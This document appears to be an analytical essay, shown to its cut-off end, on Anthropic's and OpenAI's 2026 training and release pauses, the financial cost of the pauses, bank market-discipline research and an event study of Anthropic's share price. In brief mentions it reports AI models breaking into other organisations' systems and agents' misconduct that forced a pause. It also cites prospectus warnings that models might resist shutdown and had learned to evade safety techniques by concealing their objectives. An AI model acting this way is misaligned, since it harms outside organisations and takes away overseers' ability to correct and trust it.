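His stated reasons were to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Alignment means making a model act in line with human intentions and values. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was setting up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own. It was also reviewing the data and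 exercises it trains models on, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Nolan reported that the first group would stay indefinitely. A hundred people is only about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but many of them came from the teams that build its models. Their absence could slow Anthropic long after January, so the transfers may set it back more than the delay does.

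Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Rumours had circulated the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought the claims were overblown. If Amodei's account is right, the delay was voluntary, unlike OpenAI's August and September pauses. But Anthropic may still have been under pressure, because its own models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

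Anthropic also said that when a new model advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, safety and security work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

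The 14-day wait is probably a modest loss for Anthropic. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so they miss only the extra help the new one would have given them for two weeks. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei did not say anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the model.

### The hold on general release

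Several headlines merged Anthropic's training delay with its separate pause on releasing new models. Fortune's headline for Nolan's article refers to "the release of its next AI model", although the article describes a delay in training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* separates the two in its text, reporting that Anthropic had postponed pretraining and had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

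Holding back a finished model costs Anthropic revenue immediately, because it could already be selling the model, while delaying pretraining costs it money only months later, when the next product arrives late. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially.

Despite the hold, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, limiting Mythos to vetted organisations. Freedom Bunker relays a report, from people familiar with internal debates, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had much more capable models that they considered too dangerous to release. If that is true, the companies may have been giving up more than the public could see, but investors could not take into account what they did not know about.

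### What Anthropic had already told investors

Anthropic had disclosed a pretraining delay five weeks before Amodei's essay. Its S-1, which American companies file before selling shares to the public, became public on 26 October. In its risk section, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. NDTV and *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) both describe the passage, so Tech Trenches was right that such a delay was not new.

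This was probably the same delay, but that is an inference and less certain. The length fits, as does the concern about stolen weights, and a company that planned to start in November could have decided by late October to wait. But neither news account gives dates for the delay described in the filing, and both mention only theft, whereas Amodei also cited alignment. Anthropic might have postponed the run once before October and again afterwards, which would make the total delay longer than six weeks.

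If it was a single delay, the filing makes Anthropic's account more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches acknowledges. The filing also counts against an X user's accusation, quoted by Freedom Bunker, that Anthropic missed its schedule and then rebranded the failure as "heroic moral restraint". Anthropic would have given the security explanation before the planned start in November. The run might still have been late for ordinary technical reasons.

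Investors who read the prospectus could have known about the delay before the shares began trading, so the November announcement would have contained less news than the coverage suggested. In the prospectus, Anthropic also described the delay as a business risk, warning that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

### Whether six weeks is substantial

Amodei judges the six weeks against the small gaps between competitors. He says American developers are usually a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months.

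METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which strengthens his case. If that estimate is right, a six-week delay in late 2026 gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of what the delay could cost. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% from the second, according to thezvi. If revenue kept growing at that rate and the delay pushed all future sales back by six weeks, revenue in any given quarter would be about 16% lower than otherwise, or $2.6 billion at the scale of the third quarter. The real loss could be much smaller, because existing models will keep selling and smaller-scale research is continuing, or larger if customers left for good.

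More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes whether or not it starts a training run on time. But it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, even before its stock-market offering, so it could easily survive a loss of a few billion dollars.

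Critics compare the six-week delay with Anthropic's own record. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic held back Mythos for four months and that Amodei discussed the cost only months later, in a post on X. The delay was shorter but came with a long essay and a legislative programme. Products that bring in money kept coming out, while the delayed training run was one that no outsider could observe.

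The same newsletter objects that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. This is a strong objection, and Amodei partly concedes it, writing in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic could answer it by stating in advance what it must achieve before January and letting an outside evaluator confirm that it has. The company has promised some evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have so far provided less, partly to protect their intellectual property.

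Six weeks looks like a substantial share of a competitive lead but a small share of Anthropic's resources. Whether it is long enough to make the next model much safer depends on how the company uses the time, and outsiders cannot judge that yet.

### How the acts compare

The table applies four questions to each act. The answers on cost are partly guesses, because neither company has published figures.

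| Act | Could outsiders see it? | What did it cost? | Could a careless firm copy it cheaply? | Voluntary or forced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos (April to June) | Mostly, since about 50 partners used the model | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Only with a similarly powerful model, and more easily if short of chips | Voluntary, after internal tests |
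| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | Only through its own statements | At least two weeks of some training | Yes | Forced by the Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic pauses some evaluations and training (summer) | Only through its own statements | Delays to testing and some training | Yes | Forced by break-ins |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | Only through its own statements | Potentially large, with no end date | Yes if brief, no if long | Forced by agents' misconduct |
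| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Partly, since a planned release did not happen | Probably sales, while a rival had a strong new model | Yes, if the model was not fit to sell | Voluntary, after internal tests |
| Anthropic holds back general releases (autumn) | Partly, though not which models it had ready | Immediate sales | More easily if short of chips | Apparently voluntary |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November to January) | Hardly, though the prospectus adds some legal assurance | Later sales and part of its lead | Yes, if the run was late anyway | Voluntary, by its own account |
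| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models to improve others | No | Up to two weeks of extra help per model | Yes | Voluntary |

The restriction on Mythos is the most credible sign of care among these cases, because outsiders could check the danger and Anthropic had a finished product to sell. But nobody has shown that a careless developer would have lost more by waiting than a careful one, which must be true for the restriction to distinguish the two.

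Decisions about training are much harder to assess from outside than decisions about finished models. Customers notice when an expected product doesn't appear, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic delayed a training run that starts in January or had always planned to start it then.

### Promises and conduct

Anthropic weakened its written promises in the same year that it began holding back models. A revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it imposes on itself as its models become more capable, took effect on 24 February 2026. The revision made pausing depend on Anthropic's lead over competitors. It dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

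According to Amodei, Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models that same month, and it withheld them until June. This was compatible with the new policy, which still allowed for a pause if Anthropic was several months ahead, as Amodei believed it was. But someone who read only the policy might have expected Anthropic to hold back less than it did.

The prospectus also gave Thezvi the impression that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. Yet the company postponed a training run without waiting for anyone else.

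Anthropic's conduct in September fits the cautious promises better. Amodei called for the industry to slow down on 12 September. Within a week, The Straits Times cited three sources who said Anthropic might launch a new model to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). Opus 5.5 came out three days after that report. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told CNBC. Her distinction is fair, since Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models. It also shows how much room a company has when it promises to slow down without saying by how much.

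Amodei made a stronger promise on 30 November, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. Thezvi saw no explanation of how the company would recognise that it had reached that point. Until Anthropic says what evidence would lead it to stop, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping the promise.

OpenAI published its own statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. As Tech Trenches notes, they set no numerical threshold or timeline and named nobody to enforce the limits.

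This was a promise, and OpenAI gave up nothing by making it that day. It is also poor evidence that Anthropic's delay had influenced a rival, because OpenAI had probably been preparing the statement before Amodei's essay appeared. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Any evidence that Anthropic's example leads competitors to slow down will have to come from their release dates and training schedules in 2027.

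## What depositors and bondholders did to risky banks

Since the 1980s, economists have been measuring how investors treat risky banks. Their results are the best guide to how strong market discipline can be, because nobody will know for some years whether the pauses of 2026 changed how investors treat AI developers.

Bliss and Flannery explain why banks suit this research. Banks run mostly on borrowed money, so a small fall in the value of a bank's loans wipes out much of its shareholders' stake, which should make shareholders unusually alert to risk. American bank holding companies, which own banks, are also fairly alike and file detailed accounts with the Federal Reserve. Many have both shares and bonds that investors trade. Economists have also traced bank runs back to 1800, so there are many failures to study.

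### What a risky bank should pay

A lender who might not get all its money back will ask for more interest. Suppose a safe government bond pays an interest rate of f, a bank has a probability p of failing within the year, and a lender would recover a fraction R of its loan if the bank failed. A lender that cares only about the average outcome will accept an interest rate r that satisfies

(1 − p)(1 + r) + p·R = 1 + f

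The left side is what the lender can expect to receive for each dollar it lends to the bank, and the right side is what it would receive from the government.

The table below uses invented figures. The safe rate is 4%, and uninsured depositors recover 90 cents on the dollar when a bank fails. Holders of subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays last among its creditors, recover 20 cents.

| Lender | Rate if the bank has a 0.5% chance of failing | Rate if the bank has a 3% chance of failing | Difference |
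|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured depositor | 4.07% | 4.43% | 0.36 points |
| Subordinated bondholder | 4.42% | 6.60% | 2.18 points |
| Subordinated bondholder who sees a 90% chance of a full government rescue | 4.04% | 4.25% | 0.21 points |

The bondholder's rate is six times as sensitive to the bank's risk as the depositor's, because the bondholder has more to lose. Bondholders also gain nothing extra if a risky strategy pays off. Subordinated debt usually doesn't mature for years, so its holders can't demand their money back at the first rumour and have to assess the bank's condition before they lend.

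Many economists expected subordinated bondholders to monitor banks well, and some proposed requiring large banks to issue subordinated debt regularly. A Federal Reserve task force studied the idea. In 1999, Congress passed a related rule that, according to Bliss and Flannery, required the largest nationally chartered banks to have at least one outstanding debt issue rated A or better.

However, yields are a noisy measure of risk. A bond's yield can also be high because few people trade the bond, its last quoted price is old, or its contract has unusual terms. Anyone testing for market discipline has to separate these effects from investors' opinion of the bank.

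### Bondholders and the prospect of a rescue

*Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields* (Flannery and Sorescu, 1996) examines what major American banks paid on subordinated debt between 1983 and 1991. The basic test compares each bond's spread (its yield minus that of a government bond of similar maturity) with accounting measures of the bank's risk. If bondholders are monitoring banks, riskier banks should have wider spreads.

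For much of the 1980s, bondholders did not demand higher rates from riskier banks. Researchers studying prices from 1983 and 1984 found no significant link between bond spreads and accounting measures of risk, and Flannery and Sorescu found none for 1985 to 1988. The government had rescued every creditor of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, in 1984, so bondholders at other large banks could reasonably expect the same treatment. According to Bliss and Flannery's summary of the research, rates on bank debentures clearly reflected differences in the probability of default by the end of the decade.

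Flannery and Sorescu concluded that investors had responded rationally as the government changed its policy on absorbing private losses. In the table, the gap between a safe bank's rate and a risky bank's rate shrinks from 2.18 points to 0.21 when bondholders think a rescue is very likely. A researcher could easily miss a gap that small in noisy data.

This change over time is better evidence of monitoring than a simple correlation, because the link appeared when bondholders had more of their own money at stake. It is not conclusive, since American banks also made heavy losses on property around 1990, which might have made bondholders more attentive regardless of government policy. Flannery and Sorescu firmly rejected the idea that investors cannot tell one major bank's risks from another's, but said they had not established that market discipline can control banks.

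### Depositors in Argentina, Chile and Mexico

Depositors can respond to a risky bank more simply than bondholders can, because many of them can withdraw their money on any working day. In *Do Depositors Punish Banks for Bad Behavior?*, Martinez Peria and Schmukler (2001) found that depositors in Argentina, Chile and Mexico during the 1980s and 1990s, a period that included banking crises, withdrew money from riskier banks and required higher interest rates from them.

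Risky banks paid higher interest and still lost deposits, probably because depositors had become reluctant to lend to them. A bank that simply wanted fewer deposits would have had no reason to pay more for those that remained.

Losing deposits could still be what weakens a bank, because the bank may have to sell assets cheaply to cover the withdrawals. In an earlier version of the paper, Martinez Peria and Schmukler (1999) used a statistical method designed to address this problem, and the result held. A bank's own condition mattered at least as much to deposits as the other influences they measured.

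Even small, insured depositors withdrew money from risky banks. Perhaps they doubted that the insurer would pay promptly or in full, which would have been reasonable in countries with recent financial crises. Their behaviour may therefore not show how depositors act where people trust the insurance. Consistent with this explanation, research in Europe has found considerable evidence of depositor discipline in Switzerland but little in Poland, where the state insured deposits fully and owned many of the banks.

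Martinez Peria and Schmukler also found that depositors responded more strongly to bank risk after a crisis than before it. People who have just watched banks fail are probably more alert to which one might fail next. If investors in AI behave the same way, they may not distinguish carefully between developers until after a serious accident.

During a crisis, depositors may hardly distinguish between banks. Levy-Yeyati, Martinez Peria and Schmukler (2004), in *Market Discipline under Systemic Risk*, studied bank runs in emerging economies, including Argentina, and found that risk to the whole system sometimes overshadowed depositors' response to a bank's own condition. This can be rational. A bank whose customers earn pesos and owe dollars can have healthy accounts in one quarter and be ruined by a devaluation in the next, so its past accounts are a poor guide to its risk. But well-run banks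 can then lose deposits along with reckless ones, which weakens the reward for prudence.

### Whether managers changed course

The evidence that investors notice risk is fairly strong, but Bliss and Flannery found much less evidence that investors influence managers.

They collected 2,490 quarterly observations of bank holding companies, which between them had 761 bonds outstanding at some point in the period. They then tracked 18 measures of what managers did, such as issuing shares, raising the dividend or expanding the bank. In simplified form, the test has two equations:

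A(t) = a₀ + a₁·R(t−1) + a₂·X(t−1) + ε(t)

R(t) = b₀ + b₁·ε(t) + b₂·X(t) + η(t)

A is the managers' action in a given quarter, R is the return on the company's shares or bonds beyond that of the market, and X is other news about the company's condition. ε is the part of the action that investors could not have predicted, and η is whatever remains unexplained. Investors influence managers only if managers act differently after their securities have done well or badly (a₁ is not zero) and investors care about the action when it comes (b₁ is not zero).

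The results from the first equation were somewhat encouraging. Past returns helped slightly to predict what managers did for 12 of the 18 measures. The model explained about 58% of the variation in the growth of companies' common stock with past returns included, compared with about 55% without them.

In the second equation, share prices reacted significantly to only three or four of the 18 measures, depending on how Bliss and Flannery classified past returns, and bond prices reacted to only one. Managers tended to behave differently after a bad quarter, but there was almost no evidence that they did what investors wanted.

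For example, share prices tended to rise when a company unexpectedly raised its dividend, which suggests that shareholders wanted higher dividends. But companies whose shares had fallen were less likely to raise their dividends. Under Bliss and Flannery's method, this counts as perverse influence, because managers did the opposite of what shareholders wanted. Depositors might approve, though, since a struggling bank is safer if it keeps its cash.

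Managers may also have had trouble interpreting market signals. After adjusting for the wider market, a company's shares and bonds moved in the same direction in only 55% of quarters. In the rest, one group of investors did relatively well while the other did relatively badly. In the cruder test that looked only at the direction of effects, bondholders' influence was about as likely to be harmful as helpful, with seven significant cases against eight.

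More recent evidence, including the volatility warnings described earlier, gives more support to the idea that managers respond to the stock market. Baele and colleagues found that when the market valued banks below the average for similar banks, their managers changed both their long-term targets and how quickly they moved towards them. But responding to the market does not necessarily make managers more careful. Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016) used data from 2007 and 2013 and found that market discipline rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest American financial institutions, so managers there who did what the share price encouraged would have made their banks more dangerous.

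It seems likely that bank investors can monitor risk when they expect to bear the losses, and that managers sometimes respond. It is much less certain that the response makes the bank safer.

Investors' influence is clearest in emergencies. Bliss and Flannery mention Penn Central, an American railway company that had to file for bankruptcy after lenders refused to renew its short-term debt. The lenders affected what its managers did next, but too late to prevent the failure.

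### Silicon Valley Bank

Something similar happened much faster at Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank served technology and life-science companies, many of them start-ups that relied on venture capital. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised.

The bank put much of this money into long-dated, government-backed mortgage securities. These carried little risk of default but lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022. At the same time, investors cut back on funding start-ups, so the bank's customers began to draw down their deposits.

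On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by issuing shares, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. A successful share issue would have more than covered the loss. But depositors took the announcement as a sign of distress, and on 9 March they withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank told its supervisors to expect withdrawals of over $100 billion more on 10 March. It didn't have the cash or collateral to pay, and California's banking regulator closed it that morning.

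Silicon Valley Bank held about $175 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank Failures*. Customers withdrew nearly a quarter of that amount in one day, and withdrawals over two days would have totaled about 80% of it.

Such a run can be rational even if most depositors think the bank will probably survive. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. If a start-up had $10 million of uninsured money there and would lose 10% of it in a failure, a 1% chance of failure would mean an expected loss of $10,000. If moving the money to another bank cost $1,000 in staff time and inconvenience, the start-up should leave once it thought the chance of failure was above 0.1%. It would also have to consider what other customers would do, because their withdrawals make failure more likely. Many of the bank's customers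 shared the same venture capital investors and could warn each other quickly.

Depositors could infer from Silicon Valley Bank's announcement that managers were acting to strengthen the bank, but also that it was weak enough to need it. They reacted much more strongly to the bad news. The bank added to their concern by also lowering its forecasts for the year and saying that two rating agencies were considering negative action. So did another troubled lender, Silvergate, which announced on the same day that it would wind itself up. A developer's pause can carry the same mix of good and bad news.

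The share issue was prudent, but it followed years of carelessness, so the market was not simply punishing prudence. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* found that managers had removed protection against rising interest rates, and that when the bank failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, they had no workable plan for raising cash. They had also changed the bank's assumptions so that its measured risks were smaller. Depositors were right to think the bank was weak, but managers at other weak banks could reasonably have concluded that repairing the damage in public was more dangerous than saying nothing and hoping that interest rates would fall.

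Market discipline also came very late. As of 1 March, 12 of the 24 analysts covering the bank's shares recommended buying, 11 recommended holding and one recommended selling. Moody's had last changed the parent company's rating in 2007. The share price had fallen through 2022 along with the technology business, but was fairly stable in the period before the announcement.

Some investors had noticed the problem 11 months before the run. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, began increasing their bets against the company in April 2022, about when its unrealised losses started to mount. If depositors had asked for steadily higher interest rates during those months, managers would have had a reason and the time to change course. Instead, depositors put almost no pressure on the bank over its risks until 9 March, when the pressure was so great that no manager could have responded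 usefully.

Supervisors did little better than investors with Silicon Valley Bank. They issued a formal finding about its interest-rate risk in November 2022 and planned to downgrade its rating, but the bank failed before they had finished. Its failure suggests that investors can't be relied on to make up for slow regulators, but it isn't evidence that regulators would notice trouble sooner than investors.

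### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer is unlikely to suffer a run like this one, because it has little funding that resembles deposits. Shareholders who lose confidence in Anthropic can sell their shares to someone else, but they can't withdraw their money from the company. A fall in the share price would make future fundraising more expensive, but Anthropic has large cash reserves and could still pay its staff next month.

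Timing could still matter for a developer that needs new money. Silicon Valley Bank revealed its loss and asked investors for capital on the same day, when it was most vulnerable to a bad reaction. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when the company already had the money from its stock-market offering. A private developer that paused shortly before a funding round would take a greater risk, since its investors could refuse to take part. This may make a pause more convincing, because the developer has more to lose, but it also gives the firms most dependent on outside money the strongest reason to avoid one.

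Researchers will have far less data on AI developers than on banks. Bliss and Flannery had 2,490 quarterly observations and still called their main tests inconclusive. Five developers with listed shares would need about 125 years to produce as many. Analysts can check whether banks that failed had more overdue loans beforehand, but no leading AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so investors can only guess which warning signs matter for AI.

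There is also no agreed measure of how risky an AI developer is. METR has estimated how quickly Anthropic is improving its models, but that progress could make a model more useful, more dangerous or both. A common measure would help but wouldn't be enough. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's main capital ratio, which compares a bank's own funds with its risk-weighted assets, was 12%, against an average of 10% for large banks. It looked safer than its peers partly because accounting rules allowed it to carry most of its securities at historical cost rather than market value.

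When a bank fails, its lenders are among the first to lose money, but an AI model could do great harm to strangers while its developer kept paying interest on time. Bondholders would have little reason to demand higher interest for that risk unless they expected lawsuits, new laws or lost customers to threaten their repayment. More lending to AI developers would therefore lead more investors to watch for bankruptcy, but they would monitor safety only indirectly.

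The distinction between monitoring a firm and influencing its managers is the lesson from banking that best applies to AI developers. Banks have far more data, clearer measures of risk and lenders more directly exposed to losses, yet it is still hard to show that their investors made managers more careful. It would be surprising if investors in AI had more influence.

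## Whether investors reprice AI developers

The training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was the only 2026 pause by Anthropic or OpenAI that came when the developer had a daily share price. Researchers usually measure investors' reaction to such news with an event study, which estimates how far a share price moved beyond what the whole market's movement explains.

### The event study of 30 November

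Economists call the unexplained part of a share's movement the abnormal return:

AR = R − E(R | Rm)

R is the share's actual return that day, Rm is the market's return, and E(R | Rm) is the return one would expect from the share given what the market did. Researchers usually work out the expected return from a straight line:

E(R | Rm) = α + β·Rm

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average daily drift. Researchers normally estimate both from several months of returns before the event.

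Anthropic closed at $91.88 on Friday 27 November and at $106.45 on Monday 30 November, a return of 15.86% (14.57 ÷ 91.88). The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The share is too new for a reliable estimate of β, so the table uses several values of β and sets α to zero.

| Assumed β | Expected return | Abnormal return |
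|---|---|---|
| 1 (moves one-for-one with the market) | 1.45% | 14.4 points |
| 2 (moves twice as much) | 2.90% | 13.0 points |
| 4.75 (moves as it did the Friday before) | 6.89% | 9.0 points |

The last row uses figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), which reported that the Nasdaq rose 2.31% that day. Even on that extreme assumption, the market accounts for less than half of Monday's rise.

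Whether the rise was unusual for this share is harder to judge, because Anthropic had traded on only six earlier days, which give five close-to-close returns. Those days were turbulent. On 25 November the share fell as low as $73.85 and closed at $82.79, 12% above its low, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). The Friday gain was also an abnormal return of 8.7 points if β is 1, even though Anthropic had not announced a pause that day.

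To judge whether an abnormal return could be due to chance, researchers normally divide it by its typical daily variation. If that variation were 3 points, a return of 14.4 points would give a ratio of 4.8, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it were 8 points, the ratio would be 1.8, just below the usual threshold of about 2. Five returns are too few to tell which figure is closer to the actual variation.

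Even a significant result would show only that something moved the share price that day. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) states that a price change can be credited to a particular kind of news only if no other news that matters to prices systematically arrives at the same time. That study, described below, averages over 30 dates, so unrelated news tends to cancel out, which can't happen with a single date.

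### What else happened that day

Reuters reported on 30 November that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, thought this was the most important of many factors behind the rise in Anthropic's stock.

Other companies' share prices support his view. Cloudflare rose 11.9%, Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, Zscaler 8.8% and CrowdStrike 8.3%, according to a Korean market report by 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. All four sell security products, which customers might buy if they feared for their encryption. A six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run is a much weaker reason to buy them. News that could raise Cloudflare's shares by 12% probably also affected those of the company behind the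 discovery, although we can't tell from these prices by how much.

Index funds may also have been buying. They have to buy any share that joins the index they copy, whatever they think of the company. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock-market article, gives two dates for Anthropic's entry into MSCI's global indexes, 3 December and the close of trading on 30 November. If the earlier date is right, the funds had to buy on the afternoon of 30 November. Even if the later one is right, other traders could have bought that day in anticipation.

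Such buying can move the price a lot when few shares are for sale. Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion from about 976 million shares at $83 each. Those shares were only about 7% of the 13.3 billion implied by the company's market value, and lock-up agreements stopped most existing holders from selling all of theirs.

*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations. The investment bank Baird began covering the share on the same Monday with a price target of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. The share had closed below its issue price the previous week, which attracted bargain hunters.

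Some observers did give the delay credit. 정 relays the view that stronger safety measures had raised confidence in the company, alongside the explanation about bargain hunters. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* classed revenue growth and the MSCI inclusion as positive news but the delay as neutral, since it might put off a product and could also support trust. The delay was also not entirely news, because investors could have read about one in Anthropic's prospectus five weeks earlier.

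### Whether the delay could be worth $190 billion

The rise added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or just under $8 billion every six weeks. The day's gain was about 24 times what Anthropic would lose if the delay wiped out six weeks of revenue, which it won't.

If the delay caused the whole rise, investors must have thought it removed a great deal of risk. Suppose they had seen a 20% chance of an accident that would leave the shares worthless. To raise the company's value by 14.4%, the delay would have had to cut that chance to about 8.5% (0.915 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.144). Six more weeks of work on security and alignment would be very unlikely to reduce the risk that much.

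A defender of the signalling argument could reply that investors learned something about Anthropic's character, which would affect many future decisions. That could justify a larger gain than the six weeks alone would. But Anthropic had presented itself as cautious for years, so it would be odd for one announcement to change investors' view of the company so much.

It is quite possible that the delay accounts for a small part of the rise. One percent of Anthropic's value before the announcement was about $12 billion, which would more than cover six weeks of lost revenue. The trouble is that nobody could detect an effect of that size in one day's trading. If a developer's abnormal return typically varied by 5 points a day, a researcher would need about 100 pauses to distinguish an average effect of 1 point from chance:

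n = (2 × 5 ÷ 1)² = 100

A researcher would learn more by comparing minute-by-minute share prices with the publication times of Amodei's essay and the Reuters report than by waiting for another 99 pauses. The share opened at $96.62, so about a third of the day's gain came before normal trading began.

Investors reward caution only if they treat the pausing firm better than its competitors, so rivals' shares matter too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4% on 30 November. Anthropic's shares rose 8.5 percentage points more, but Alphabet is an imperfect comparison because it is an investor in Anthropic and gains when Anthropic's shares rise. OpenAI, the only other leading developer that was pausing at the time, had no share price to compare.

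### The first days of December

The gain lasted, at least for the first few days.

| Date | Anthropic's share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November | $91.88 at the close | American shares rise after Thanksgiving |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close | The delay, the encryption report and possibly index buying |
| 1 December | $112.67 during trading | Anthropic says the encryption flaws pose no practical danger today |
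| 2 December | $111.78 at the close | |
| 3 December | $121.04 at the close | Eight technology companies back a faster move to new encryption |

By 3 December, Anthropic's shares had risen for six sessions in a row and stood 32% above their price before the announcement. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* said the rally had erased the heavy losses of the company's first week on the market.

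This is some evidence that index funds were not the sole cause, since a price that rises only because funds must buy would tend to fall back once they finish. But the funds may not have finished buying. If MSCI added the share on 3 December, funds bought again on the day of the record. Anthropic was also due to join the Russell 1000 on 11 December.

Encryption was also still in the news. CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, reported in *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* that Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike each rose about 13% on 3 December, and that analysts saw a commercial opportunity in Anthropic's cryptography research. Anthropic announced plans for a laboratory in India the same day, according to *Anthropic plant KI-Labor*, a Reuters report on cash.ch.

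A longer event study therefore doesn't solve the problem of the single day, because it gives investors more time to think about the delay but also takes in more unrelated news. For example, finanzen.at expected that holders of up to 303 million locked-up shares would be free to sell them from 15 December. That is almost a third of the number Anthropic sold in its offering, so a fall in the price then would be weak evidence that investors had reconsidered safety.

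### Buying shares after 93 pages of warnings

Anthropic's stock-market offering shows what investors would pay after the company had warned them at length about its dangers. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a more technical warning that the company's models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might make their alignment harder for the company to measure.

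Investors bought the shares despite these warnings. Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at between $70 and $78, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian summary of press reports. The final price was $83, 12% above the middle of that range, and the proceeds imply that Anthropic sold more shares than planned. The shares began trading at $111.50.

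(Reports of the total differ. The Associated Press gives $81 billion and CNBC $93.5 billion. The gap of about 15% is close to the extra allotment that banks can usually sell in an offering, so both figures may be right.)

Investors did not necessarily ignore the risks. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies initial public offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Investors may therefore skim these sections or treat them as legal protection. The main danger was also familiar, because Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have been worth without the risks. Perhaps investors discounted the shares for danger and still found them attractive.

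In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal form could also make some investors mark the shares down. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Any such discount did not prevent strong demand for the offering.

Thezvi complained that Anthropic's prospectus was too reassuring. He thought the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic values its public reputation for caution but expected investors to prefer hearing less about it. This is indirect evidence of what investors want, but Anthropic had a strong reason to judge them correctly.

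### Why share prices can't single out a threat of extinction

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect much from the warnings about human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi compare two assets that pay out on the same future date, one paying Y and the other Y′. They show that the ratio of the two prices is

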